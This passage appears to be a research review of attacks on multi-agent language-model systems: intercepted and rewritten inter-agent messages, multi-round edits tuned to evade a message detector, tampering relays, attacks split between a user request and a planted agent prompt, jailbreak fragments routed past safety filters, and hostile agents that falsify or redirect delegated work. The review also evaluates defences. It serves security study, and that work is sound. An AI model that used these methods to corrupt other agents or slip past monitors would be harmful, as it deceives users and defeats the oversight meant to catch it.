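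The attacker had one of two goals. The first was to change the output in a specific way. On multiple-choice questions, the attacker tried to move the answer letter four places forward in the alphabet, and on programming problems, to add a function that lists the contents of the computer's user directory. The second goal was denial of service, which succeeded if the system refused the task. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across frameworks and subjects, in per cent.

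| Topology and victim | Shifted answer letter | Added function | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three agents, second is the victim | 77.4–93.1 | 95.2–98.5 | 84.5–99.3 |
| Tree of two parents with two children each, first child is the victim | 40.7–52.3 | 90.4–94.7 | 69.5–93.7 |
| Complete graph of three agents, second is the victim | 43.9–72.6 | 92.4–96.3 | 74.8–97.1 |
| Random links among four agents, second is the victim | 40.8–61.2 | 73.1–82.6 | 63.8–96.3 |

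All 64 rates behind this table are above 40 per cent. The chain has the highest rate in 12 of the 16 comparisons between topologies because its third agent, which submits the answer, receives only what the second one sends. The user's question goes only to the first agent, so once the second agent follows the attacker, the third has nothing to compare the second's message with. In the other topologies, agents can object to each other's answers.

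The feedback loop probably adds little to the attack in a chain topology. The first agent never receives the second agent's replies, so the messages the attacker intercepts don't show whether the instruction worked. He et al. report no run without the loop, so its value in the other topologies is also unknown.

He and colleagues suggest that agents accept the extra function because it leaves the requested program working, while a changed answer is easier to notice. Ordinary software could notice a changed answer even more easily, because the questions have four options, A to D, and the attack turns these into E to H. A check that the answer is one of the original four letters would have rejected every successful change to an answer. They also write that denial of service succeeds more often than the specific change on all tasks. That holds for the multiple-choice questions, but on the programming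 problems the added function succeeded more often in 15 of 16 comparisons.

### The victim's position

The choice of victim can matter more than the topology. He and colleagues repeated the biology test on victims in different positions, with the shifted answer letter as the goal.

| Victim | AutoGen | Camel |
|---|---|---|
| Child in the tree | 40.7% | 68.2% |
| Parent in the tree | 67.4% | 96.5% |
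| Second speaker in the complete graph | 43.9% | 48.7% |
| Third and last speaker in the complete graph | 95.3% | 97.2% |

Parents in the tree read their children's discussion and decide the answer together, so an instruction that reaches a parent has fewer stages left to pass through. In the complete graph, no later agent can contradict the last speaker, although a separate judge model still reads the whole discussion. When the last speaker was the victim, the complete graph did slightly worse on AutoGen than the chain, where the rate was 93.1 per cent. The apparent weakness of chains may therefore come partly from placing the victim next to the end. He and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know how the agents are connected, and such an attacker could not reliably pick the best position.

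Two of Camel's figures appear to have been swapped somewhere in the paper. The main results give 48.7 per cent for the tree and 68.2 for the complete graph, while the results on position and on persuasiveness both give the reverse. If the later results are right, the tree was more vulnerable than the complete graph in this test, which contradicts He and colleagues' ranking. Some HumanEval figures also disagree, with the refusal rate for Camel's complete graph given as 95.8 per cent in one place and 82.4 in another. These discrepancies don't affect the large gap between early and late victims, but small differences between topologies deserve little weight.

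The wording of the instruction also had a large effect. The main results use the most persuasive of three versions, which has the most authoritative tone and the most supporting evidence. With the least persuasive version, the success rate for the shifted letter fell from 40.7 to 19.5 per cent in AutoGen's tree and from 43.9 to 13.6 per cent in its complete graph. The attacker had the same control of the channel in each case, so interception alone does not guarantee a success rate above 40 per cent.

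### MetaGPT and ChatDev

He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems that imitate software companies, again with the extra function as the goal. In MetaGPT, where agents acting as a product manager, an architect, a project manager and an engineer work in sequence, the attack succeeded in 75.7 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the victim and the benchmark. In ChatDev, it never succeeded when the victim was the chief executive or the chief product officer. It succeeded in 45.4 to 55.9 per cent of tasks when the victim was the chief technology officer and in 60.1 to 69.3 per cent when it was the programmer.

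The difference comes from what each agent can pass on. MetaGPT is a chain with no stage that monitors or corrects messages. ChatDev divides the work into phases and fixes the goal and expected output of each. In the demand analysis phase, for example, agents may discuss only what form the product should take. An instruction to add a function doesn't fit that output, so it never reaches the agents that write code. The instruction does fit the coding phase, which includes the technology officer and the programmer.

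The zeros therefore show that one kind of attack goal can't succeed in one kind of phase. An attacker who wanted ChatDev to build a different product might have more success targeting the chief executive agent, but He and colleagues did not test this. They also note that strict formats don't suit systems whose agents need to debate freely.

MetaGPT does not fit the pattern that attacks on later victims do more damage. Its lowest rates, 75.7 and 80.4 per cent, came when the victim was the engineer, the last of the four. Perhaps an unwanted function is harder to question once an architect has written it into the design. The results on SoftwareDev, the third benchmark, also need caution because they may rest on only 11 tasks. ChatDev's rates there are consistent with 5 and 7 successes in 11, and MetaGPT's 100 per cent may rest on the same number of tasks.

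### Retests on newer models

Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, rebuilt Agent-in-the-Middle from its published description because no official code was public. They ran AutoGen and Camel on Gemma-4-31B, an open model from 2026. AutoGen failed on every programming task in every topology. The other results varied widely.

| Framework and task | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
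| AutoGen, MMLU | 20.1 | 57.9 | 83.7 | 78.2 |
| Camel, MMLU | 89.8 | 1.4 | 26.6 | 3.1 |
| Camel, MBPP | 54.1 | 16.4 | 21.5 | 17.8 |
| Camel, HumanEval | 59.1 | 37.8 | 22.0 | 29.0 |

The chain is the weakest topology in Camel and the strongest in AutoGen on MMLU. Lun and colleagues conclude that a system's robustness can't be inferred from its topology. Their success rates are not directly comparable with the originals, because they wrote their own attack text, used a wider set of science questions and counted any output that the manipulation made incorrect as a success. They treat the absolute figures as only indicative. Still, success in the retest was not always above 40 per cent and chains were not always the easiest target, which contradicts two of the original generalisations.

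MetaGPT, by contrast, remained easy to attack. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, the attack succeeded on 90 per cent of HumanEval tasks and 100 per cent of MBPP tasks.

In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models pass on malicious content, though they did not intercept messages. They ran a ten-agent system on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 in turn. Instructions planted in retrieved documents typically passed through four to six agents, and the system recovered the correct result in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. In another test, a false process answered in place of a legitimate agent, and later agents accepted and forwarded its content in 76 to 78 per cent of runs. The second half of Agent-in-the-Middle, in which other agents trust what the victim sends, therefore still works on models from 2025 and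 early 2026. No published test appears to cover interception between agents on the strongest models of late 2026.

### Small edits over several rounds

Agent-in-the-Middle's instructions are conspicuous, so a filter that reads messages can flag a sudden order to refuse a task or change the format of an answer. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, describes an attack called MAST that spreads the manipulation over several rounds and limits how much each message changes.

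The attacker in MAST controls some of the links between agents and monitors the system over a long period. A small language model chooses an overall goal for the attack based on the system's task. In each round, it picks an agent to influence and a way to influence it, or leaves the messages alone to avoid detection. The model learns to make these choices from simulated attacks, in which a search procedure tries many sequences of edits and a second model estimates how far each edit moves the system off course. Before the attacker sends an edited message, software checks that its core meaning and its full text are each similar enough to the original to score above a set threshold.

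In one example, the attacker altered quantitative relationships in the agents' reasoning about a physics question during the first two rounds. The attacker changed nothing in the third round, but the errors kept spreading and the agents agreed on a wrong answer.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, for both the agents and a detector that inspected every message. They covered six sets of tasks in three topologies. The comparison with Agent-in-the-Middle averages results across that attack's three levels of persuasiveness. Stealth appears to be the share of messages that the detector accepted.

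| Attack | Success | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | 71.8–95.3% | 67.5–82.6% |
| Agent-in-the-Middle, specific change | 47.6–81.8% | 29.6–48.5% |
| Agent-in-the-Middle, refusal | 62.2–84.6% | 12.1–31.9% |

MAST had a higher success rate than Agent-in-the-Middle in 16 of 18 settings, but the comparison favours MAST. It chooses its own goal for each task and counts as successful when the output shows that goal, whereas Agent-in-the-Middle has to achieve a fixed one. MAST can also choose which agent to influence, which may explain why it did best on coding and research tasks in the tree structure, where Agent-in-the-Middle, with its fixed victim, tended to do worse.

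The advantage in stealth is more convincing, because removing the limit on meaning lowered stealth by about 20 to 25 percentage points. Even so, a detector that accepts 75 per cent of altered messages would catch 58 per cent of attacks that need three of them, if its decisions were independent. The paper reports success and stealth separately, so the share of attacks that succeed undetected is unknown. It also doesn't report how often the detector flags unaltered messages.

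Without training, the attack's success rate fell from 74.6–90.2 per cent to 31.9–36.3 per cent. No experiment restricted the attacker to a single round, so the effect of spreading the edits over several rounds remains unmeasured.

When MAST was retested with stronger models as the agents, it succeeded in 63.7 to 84.6 per cent of cases against GPT-4o and in 63.1 to 86.3 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* calls the decline in success marginal, but when agents arranged in a chain answered MMLU questions, the success rate was almost 18 percentage points lower with GPT-4o than with Llama.

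### Who can alter the traffic

Every rate so far comes from an experiment whose code gave the attacker control of a link. Frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mainly run on one machine, with no network link for an outsider to intercept. Lun and colleagues simulated their routes inside a single process. The results therefore measure what happens after an interception, but not how often one is possible.

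Properly configured TLS between separate servers stops both Agent-in-the-Middle and MAST, because both attacks depend on reading and replacing messages. They remain possible where links are unencrypted, where the software does not check certificates, or where the attacker controls an intermediary that decrypts the traffic. Lun and colleagues consider this last case, in which agents communicate through a message broker or a third-party gateway.

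Researchers have measured this risk mainly for a related kind of intermediary, the relay between an agent and its language model. Developers use relays to save money or to reach several providers through one account. An agent's request to its model contains the messages it has received from other agents, so a relay could alter those messages even if the link between the agents is secure.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, tested relay attacks on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the relay rewrote the model's tool call, agents carried out the attacker's action in 89.1 per cent of cases on a benchmark of agent tasks, though the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 61.9 per cent. Direct prompt injection averaged 42.6 per cent on the same benchmark. Luo and colleagues caution that the two attacks are not directly comparable, because an injection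 works only if the model follows it, whereas rewriting the tool call does not depend on the model's cooperation. For the same reason, an attacker whose relay can edit an agent's output does not need a composite attack.

They also tried rewriting the request on its way to the model, which is closer to Agent-in-the-Middle. This succeeded in 98.9 per cent of cases on the agent benchmark but never weakened the security of the code in APPS, a set of programming problems. Access to an agent's input therefore doesn't guarantee control over its output, even on recent models.

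Some relays between agents and models tamper with traffic. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, 2026) examined 28 paid and 400 free services and found that one paid and eight free ones injected malicious code into tool calls, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no injection in 3,332 screened responses. Four relays returned tool calls that the request had forbidden, but none did so in a second round of tests.

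The two findings are compatible. If 9 in 428 services tamper, a random sample of 20 would contain none that do about two times in three. Wu and colleagues also sent only simple, isolated requests, and note that some attacks might begin only in longer conversations or when an agent uses tools. Neither study examined messages between agents, so the frequency of tampering there is unknown.

### What survives encryption and signing

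End-to-end message signing, covered in a later section, would close the gap left by gateways and brokers. Lun and colleagues prefer signatures wherever organisations already have a key management system.

For other cases, they propose sending each message over several routes and accepting it only if more than half deliver the same version. With five routes, the attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled two or fewer and always succeeded with three or more, which they acknowledge follows from the design. The defense depends on the routes being independent, which their experiment could not test because all five shared one backend. A later section covers trust scores, which researchers have also tested against Agent-in-the-Middle.

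None of these measures protects against a sender that an attacker has already misled. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for messages that carry evidence for their claims, notes that encrypted connections and signatures establish who sent a message, but the sender is "the very party whose claims are in doubt". Encryption and signing therefore prevent interception, but not ordinary prompt injection or the spread of its effects through trusted replies.

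### The same text by another route

How much an attacker loses in that case depends on how much the channel contributed, which neither paper measures. He et al. never place the same instructions in a document or web page, and the MAST experiments compare it with other attacks that use different text. For the added function, the success rate without any attack is presumably close to zero, since a legitimate program would not need it. Testing for an interaction effect would still require two of the four conditions, the injection without the channel attack and the channel attack without the injection.

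The persuasiveness test helps separate the effect of the text from that of the channel, because it changes only the text. In AutoGen's complete graph, stronger wording alone raised attack success by 30 percentage points. Measuring the channel's effect would require a test that delivers the same text in different ways.

Prompt injection may add almost nothing to a denial-of-service attack on a chain of agents. An attacker who can replace the message to the second agent can also discard it, which leaves the third agent with nothing to work with. By the definitions used here, MAST's physics example is a channel attack without prompt injection, because the attacker planted false quantities but no instruction. MAST's other edits do steer agents towards particular actions, and the paper doesn't separate the two kinds in its results.

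Studies of other attacks suggest that the route by which a message reaches a model can greatly affect how the model responds. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested executed a malicious command when a peer agent requested it, without any persuasive wording. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) tested the effect of the route more directly by giving models the same false data either as text in the prompt or as the result of a tool call. GPT-5.1 always trusted the data from the tool but never trusted it in the prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o each trusted it about equally often either way.

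Agent-in-the-Middle's main results come from GPT-4o. If messages between agents have the same effect as tool results, the channel in those tests may have delivered the text to the victim without making it much more persuasive. On a model like GPT-5.1, the channel could determine whether the attack works.

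## Attacks split into parts that message routing joins

Agent-in-the-Middle puts its whole instruction into one message, where a filter can find it. An attacker can make detection harder by splitting the instruction across several places and letting the system reassemble it. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) calls this payload splitting and gives the example of an agent that screens job applicants. The attacker scatters fragments of an instruction through a CV, and they take effect only when the model processes the sections together.

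In a multi-agent system, routing determines which agent receives which part of a task, and it can also join the parts of an attack. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng place one part of an attack in the user's request and the other in the hidden instructions of a remote agent. The attack is meant to work only if the system sends the first part to the agent that holds the second.

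### A key in the request, a template in the agent

Suppose the travel service has a third specialist, an account agent that looks up reward points, and an attacker has tampered with its instructions. A user asks for flights, a rewards balance and hotel suggestions, and the orchestrator divides the request into three segments, one for each specialist. The segment about rewards contains a key, a short string that does nothing by itself. The account agent contains the attacker's template, which is text placed before, after or around the incoming segment. The template makes the agent's model behave differently if the key is present.

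The attacker doesn't change the orchestrator or any model's weights, but must edit the remote agent's prompt and get the key into the user's request. The attacker might edit the prompt by tampering with a ready-made one that the agent's developer downloads. To get the key into the request, the attacker might publish a prompt for users to copy, or choose as the key a phrase that many users type anyway. The experiments assume that the attacker has done both.

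Arif and colleagues count an attack as successful under this condition, where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

activation = [the key is in the segment] × [the segment reaches the compromised agent] × [the marker is in that agent's output].

The marker is a fixed word that stands in for harmful behaviour. Whether the segment arrives is a matter of chance. For an account-related segment that contains the key,

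P(route) = α + ρ, up to a maximum of 1.

Here α is the baseline probability that an account-related segment goes to the compromised agent, and ρ is the routing bias, the extra probability that comes from the key. Multiplying by the probability that the template works once the segment has arrived gives the probability of success:

P(success) = P(route) × P(template).

If the baseline is 0.3 and the bias adds 0.5, the segment reaches the compromised agent with probability 0.8. If the template then works in 75 per cent of cases, the attack succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Without the bias, the probability of success would be 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225.

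The paper reports a correlation of 0.995 between this product and the measured success rate across nine combinations of topology and bias. This is weaker support than it sounds, because Arif and colleagues define template success as the probability of activation given that the segment arrived. Multiplying that by the probability of arrival must give the probability of activation, so the two figures can differ only because of rounding or the use of separate runs.

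### The four conditions

Arif and colleagues tested each setup with neither part, the key only, the template only, and both. Measuring an interaction effect requires all four conditions, and neither Cui and Du nor He and colleagues tested all of them.

A split attack suits this design because each part is a piece of text that an experimenter can add or leave out without changing anything else. The template-only condition also measures how often the compromised agent misbehaves for ordinary users, which an attacker would care about because misbehavior risks discovery.

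The main tests used Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from 2023 and 2024. They covered three topologies, a star, a chain and a directed acyclic graph, in which segments can branch and merge but never return to an agent they have left. An optimisation procedure chose which segment carried the key, where the template went and how strong the routing bias was. The table gives the mean success rate across the three topologies with both parts present, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

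| Model | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 23% (10–40) | 60% (40–100) |
| Mistral-7B | 30% (10–40) | 60% (40–100) |
| Llama-3-8B | 33% (20–40) | 65% (30–100) |

Optimisation roughly doubled the mean success rate, or slightly more than doubled it, but the rate for Llama-3-8B's worst topology rose by only 10 points. The paper reports that the full procedure gave the highest minimum and mean for every model, but its detailed results contradict this for two of the three, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Optimising only the bias and the key's position gave a mean of 73 per cent for Mistral-7B, and a mean of 67 per cent and a minimum of 60 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Also optimising the template's position seems to have helped only Gemma-2B.

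### How often the template works without its key

For the template-only condition, the detailed results don't support the paper's claim that false activations stay near zero after optimisation. One set of results for each model after full optimisation gives these rates, in per cent, and the interaction effect, in percentage points.

| Model | Neither | Key only | Template only | Both | Interaction effect |
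|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 40 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 40 |

In these results, the attack on Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B succeeds half as often without the key as with it. Presumably the small models often followed the template's instruction and ignored the condition attached to it. An agent that misbehaved on 40 or 50 per cent of ordinary requests would soon be detected, and avoiding detection is the main reason to split the attack.

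The 40-point interaction effect is still large, but imprecise. All the rates are multiples of 10 per cent, which would fit ten runs per condition, although rounding could produce the same pattern. With ten runs, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 40 points either way. The 80 per cent rate for Gemma-2B also conflicts with the summary results. If the lowest of the three topologies' rates is 40 per cent, the highest is 100 and the mean is 60, the third must be 40, so no topology can have a rate of 80. The Llama-3-8B results fail the same check.

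The stated counting rule also conflicts with the reported rates. Activation requires a key, so the template-only rate should be zero by definition. The rates of 20 to 50 per cent must come from a looser rule, probably one that counts the marker word wherever it appears. The looser rule is better for measuring an interaction, because if a success requires both parts, each part alone scores zero and the interaction effect equals the combined success rate however the models behave.

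### Results on GPT-5-mini and Llama-4-Scout

An appendix repeats the four conditions on two models from 2025, at three values of the routing bias. False activations are actually rare in these tests.

| Model | Bias | Neither | Key only | Template only | Both | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 14 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 47 | 40 |
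| Llama-4-Scout | 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 69 | 62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 51 | 44 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 73 | 65 |

The routing formula accounts for almost all the results in the column for both parts. For GPT-5-mini, a baseline of 0.3 and a template success of 0.73 reproduce all three figures: 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.22, 0.7 × 0.73 = 0.51, and, at the maximum routing probability, 1 × 0.73 = 0.73. A baseline of 0.28 and a template success of 0.69 do the same for Llama-4-Scout. Both models therefore seem to have followed the template about 70% of the time when it met its key. The steep rise from one row to the next comes from the bias, which the experimenters set.

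In these tests, the key both satisfies the template's condition and steers the segment toward the compromised agent. Leaving out the key removes both effects, so the interaction effects in the table combine them. The effect of the condition is unsurprising because the attacker wrote the template to require the key.

The effect on routing is closer to a composite attack, since it combines an injected template with the redirection of messages. The same results isolate this effect when the key is in every request, with the template as one attack and a bias of 0.8 as the other. For GPT-5-mini, the success rate is 73 per cent with both, 22 per cent with only the template, 5 per cent with only the bias and 3 per cent with neither. The interaction effect is 73 − 22 − 5 + 3 = 49 percentage points. For Llama-4-Scout, it is also 69 − 19 − 4 + 3 = 49 points.

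The interaction between prompt injection and redirection was measured in a simulation, where the size of one of the two was an input. Some interaction was bound to appear because the formula multiplies them. Sending more requests to the account agent achieves nothing if its instructions are clean, and a malicious template achieves little if requests seldom reach it.

Splitting the attack probably doesn't make it more powerful. An attacker who can edit the account agent's prompt could leave out the condition, and the agent would then misbehave on any request, with or without a key. The key conceals the attack and lets the attacker choose which requests to target. Testing an unconditional template alongside the other test conditions would show how much success the attacker loses by requiring the key.

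### Who controls the routing

The paper lists routing bias among the variables the attacker optimises, but also rules out direct attacker control over routing. Arif and colleagues reconcile the two by treating the bias as influence over routing, not control of it. Many systems choose an agent by keywords, a small classifier or similarity of meaning, so the wording of a request can affect which agent receives it.

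The experiments don't test this, though it is a reasonable description of real systems. The bias is a number inside a simulated dispatcher, and nobody had to write a request that produced it. Since a higher bias never lowers the expected success rate in the formula, an optimiser that isn't penalised for raising it will choose as much as it can. The results at 0.8 show what an attacker could do with that much influence over routing, but not how hard it would be to obtain. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the routing model is abstract and describe their findings as evidence of a class of vulnerability, not a claim about any deployed router.

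Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, found that hostile content in web pages, files or email attachments could take over communication within several real multi-agent frameworks and make them call unsafe agents, even when the individual agents were not susceptible to prompt injection. But that content was written to take control, whereas a key has to look harmless and may influence a router much less.

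The assumed baseline of 0.3 may instead be too low. A travel service with one account agent would normally send it nearly every question about reward points, so the baseline would be close to 1. An attacker who put the key in such a question would not need to bias the routing. Based on the evidence from GPT-5-mini and Llama-4-Scout, the attack would then succeed about 70 per cent of the time through ordinary routing. It would no longer be a composite attack, because the attacker would not be interfering with the messages' route.

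### A marker word in place of harm

Measuring success by whether a marker word appears makes the experiments safe and the results easy to reproduce, but it also makes the attack easier. A model may print a meaningless word on request and still refuse to forward a customer's personal data, so the template success rate of around 70 per cent is probably an overestimate for many harmful goals.

Two common safeguards lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-5-mini. Restricting remote agents to an approved list of tools reduced it from 73 to 62 per cent. This result could understate the benefit, because a tool list can block a payment or a data transfer while the marker still appears in the agent's reply and counts as a success. Giving each agent only the segment it needed reduced the rate to 58 per cent, but this safeguard can't separate the key from the template when the account agent needs the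 segment that contains the key.

### Fragments that arrive in any order

Khan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Agents Under Siege*, split a single prompt into several pieces and send them across a network of agents. The attacker can send text to one agent and wants another agent, which outsiders can't reach directly, to produce harmful output. Each link between agents carries a limited number of tokens at a time. Delays vary between links, so the pieces can arrive in any order. Safety filters monitor only some links.

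The attacker first plans routes that carry as much text as possible at the lowest estimated risk of detection. This is a standard network problem, like moving the most goods at the least cost. An automated search then adjusts the fragments until they work in whatever order the target receives them. Five fragments can arrive in 120 orders, and the full method accounts for all of them. A version that needs less computation sampled only some of the orders at each step. It succeeded in 56 per cent of cases with 64 samples, but almost never with eight or fewer.

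On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the full method had average success rates of 72.6 per cent against Llama-2-7B, 81.2 per cent against Mistral-7B and 46.2 per cent against Llama-3.1-8B. When Khan and colleagues cut the prompts of an established automated attack into fragments, it had success rates of 1.7, 32.4 and 0 per cent against the same models, though it was not designed for reordering. All three are small models from 2023 and 2024, and they did not test any commercial ones. They mention success rates of up to 94 per cent in their introduction, but the highest in the main results is 84 per cent.

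Topology had the opposite effect from what He and colleagues found with Agent-in-the-Middle. The complete graph was the most vulnerable, at about 78 per cent, and the chain was the least vulnerable, at about 60 per cent. Extra links give this attacker more routes around the stronger filters.

The fragments have to work despite limited bandwidth and unpredictable delays, but the attacker causes neither, so the attack isn't composite in the strict sense. The attacker does need to know part of the network's layout, the capacity of its links, where its filters are and what type of model the target runs on.

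A more serious limitation is that agents in this setup pass their inputs on to their neighbours and add whatever they receive to their context, whereas the orchestrator in the travel system writes new messages. Fragments tuned word by word would probably stop working if they were paraphrased. Khan and colleagues also report no run in which the target receives the same optimised text whole and in order, so it is unknown whether splitting the text helps or hinders the attack.

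### Why inspecting one message at a time fails

Both papers tested PromptGuard and several versions of Llama Guard, which are small models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Both measured detection by F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The best filter's F1 score was nearly 30 per cent lower on the fragments in *Agents Under Siege* than on plain harmful requests. In a separate test, PromptGuard did worse on shorter fragments, which give a classifier less context.

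The larger versions of Llama Guard detected a fair share of conjunctive attacks before optimisation, but their scores fell sharply afterwards, and the smallest filters then detected almost nothing. Arif and colleagues explain that filters are designed to detect malicious intent in a single prompt or output, whereas their attack spreads it across several. That explains why detection is difficult in general, but the attack was already split before optimisation, so the later drop must have another cause. Changing the position of the key or the template could make a classifier miss the attack, but routing bias can't alter the words in a message that a filter reads. Arif and colleagues don't test the effects of position and routing bias separately.

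*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) specifies more exactly when a monitor that scores one message at a time will fail. Each fragment must be harmless by itself, the assembled whole must be harmful, and the monitor must be unable to distinguish the fragments from normal traffic. A key can easily be harmless, but a strange string in a question about reward points might stand out. Automated searches often produce unnatural text, so a filter for unusual messages might catch fragments that a filter for harmful messages accepts, though an everyday phrase used as a key would pass both.

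Sometimes the system itself splits the attack. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (2026), an employee with valid credentials submits one request, and the orchestrator divides it into subtasks that each look legitimate. In 10 of 14 business scenarios, the resulting plan violated policy although every subtask passed six kinds of classifier. The paper also gives a proof that improving a classifier that checks subtasks separately cannot close this gap. Checking the whole plan and tracking where information flows caught all ten attacks without a false alarm. This is encouraging, but a sample of ten is small enough that the result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69 per cent.

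Other defences try to join the pieces before judging them. *FragBench* (2026) deals with attackers who submit each fragment in a separate session, where a safety classifier has no access to earlier requests. Its defence links a user's requests in a graph and looks for the attack they add up to. *AGATE* (2026) tracks where content came from and who authorised it across an agent's operations. It works in the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, and the paper warns that remote services can have effects that this software cannot observe.

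This limit matters for the conjunctive attack because the template is part of the account agent's prompt and never travels as a message. A monitor that examined all the travel system's messages together would find only the key and the agent's reply. To detect the attack, the travel company would have to inspect the remote agent's prompt, which the agent's owner may not allow, or send the agent similar requests with and without the suspicious string and compare the replies.

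## Compromised agents that drop, delay or redirect work

In the conjunctive attack, the template hidden in one agent's prompt changes only that agent's replies. A hostile agent that relays messages would be more powerful if it also decided where work goes next.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which every agent has this power. These systems use "hop-by-hop delegation". With no orchestrator to plan the task, each agent does the part it can, describes the remaining work and chooses which agent gets it next.

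### One question, five agents

The attacks targeted a system called AgentNet. *AgentNet* (2025) gives the log of one normal run, in which five agents, numbered 0 to 4, answered a multiple-choice question about the order of adjectives. Agents 0, 1 and 2 forwarded the question without working on it. Agent 3 worked out the order (quantity, opinion, size, age and so on), found that option A was correct and delegated the final answer. Agent 4 confirmed A and finished the task.

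Each message in such a system contains the user's original task, the work completed so far and the work that remains. If agent 2 is hostile, it could change the question to ask which option breaks the usual order, and agents 3 and 4 would then reason correctly but return a wrong answer. It could also add a false finding to the completed work, or send the question to whichever agent is worst at grammar. Or it could add a sentence that makes itself the coordinator, so that agents 3 and 4 send their results back to it instead of to the user.

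A hostile agent in this threat model may have been malicious from the start or compromised later by a prompt injection. It can send any message to agents or users, refuse work, and wait for any length of time. It has access to the other agents' names and advertised skills, and to the content of the messages it receives. It can't forge messages from other agents, change their connections, read the traffic between them, or collude with a second hostile agent. The experiments start with an already hostile agent, so the results below don't account for the chance that an injection fails.

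### Wrong answers and longer routes

The tasks came from HiddenBench, which divides the facts needed for each task among the agents so that none can solve it alone. Laws and colleagues used teams of four, made one randomly chosen agent hostile, and ran 20 tasks five times each. Without an attack, teams using gpt-6.1-sol answered 91 per cent of tasks correctly, and teams using Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model, answered 38 per cent correctly. The table gives the success rates of the attacks on integrity, which are meant to cause a wrong final answer.

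| What the hostile agent does | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a wrong answer to the user | 100% | 100% |
| Rewrites the user's task | 100% | 100% |
| Tells an honest agent to return a wrong answer | 86% | 91% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% |
| Alters the list of completed work | 43% | 56% |

These rates count only runs in which the work reached the hostile agent. On gpt-6.1-sol, that happened in 69 to 74 per cent of runs, so the "100 per cent task failure" in the paper's summary amounts to failure on about 70 per cent of the tasks the team would otherwise have solved. On Qwen, the share was lower, at 50 to 66 per cent, because agents on that model often returned an answer early.

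The rates also count only tasks that the same team had answered correctly in a run without an attack. This removes most failures unrelated to the attack on gpt-6.1-sol but not on Qwen. A model that is right 38 per cent of the time may well fail a task it has already solved once, even without an attacker. Repeating those tasks without an attack would have shown how much of the 86 and 56 per cent comes from such failures.

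Attacks on availability make the task slower or more expensive. The next table compares them with normal runs and lists the multiple for gpt-6.1-sol first, then the one for Qwen.

| What the hostile agent does | Hops | Input tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always delegates to the least capable agent | 6.7 / 3.3 | 3.7 / 1.6 | 2.7 / 2.3 |
| Asks for each result back, then delegates again | 12.3 / 9.8 | 3.5 / 2.3 | 2.4 / 2.1 |
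| Pads the task with extra text | 1.4 / 1.4 | 7.7 / 1.5 | 1.3 / 1.4 |
| Declares itself coordinator | 12.3 / 8.6 | 5.8 / 4.1 | 2.7 / 3.2 |

The paper's two largest increases, 7.7 times the tokens and 3.2 times the runtime, come from different attacks on different models. A normal run on gpt-6.1-sol took about 3 hops, 24,000 input tokens and 45 seconds. With a self-appointed coordinator, it took about 36 hops, 142,000 tokens and two minutes. The 7.7 figure mostly reflects how much padding the attacker chose to add. Laws and colleagues had to add less with Qwen because its context limit was 32,768 tokens. Small multiples such as 1.4 may arise even if the attack had no effect, because a run with many hops is more likely to reach the hostile agent and so be included in the average.

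Accuracy on gpt-6.1-sol fell from 91 per cent to between 74 and 84 per cent, so most users would still get a correct answer, but it would take longer and cost more. On Qwen, delegating to the weakest agent seems to have raised accuracy from 38 to 43 per cent. Laws and colleagues suggest that the longer route gave agents more chances to share their facts.

The coordinator attack is a composite attack because an instruction planted in the task makes honest agents redirect their messages. Delegating to the weakest agent needs no planted instruction, so it is only a channel attack. The two attacks can't serve as conditions of one experiment because they send the work to different places. Measuring an interaction effect would require, among other things, a run in which the coordinator instruction comes from a document and no agent in the chain is hostile.

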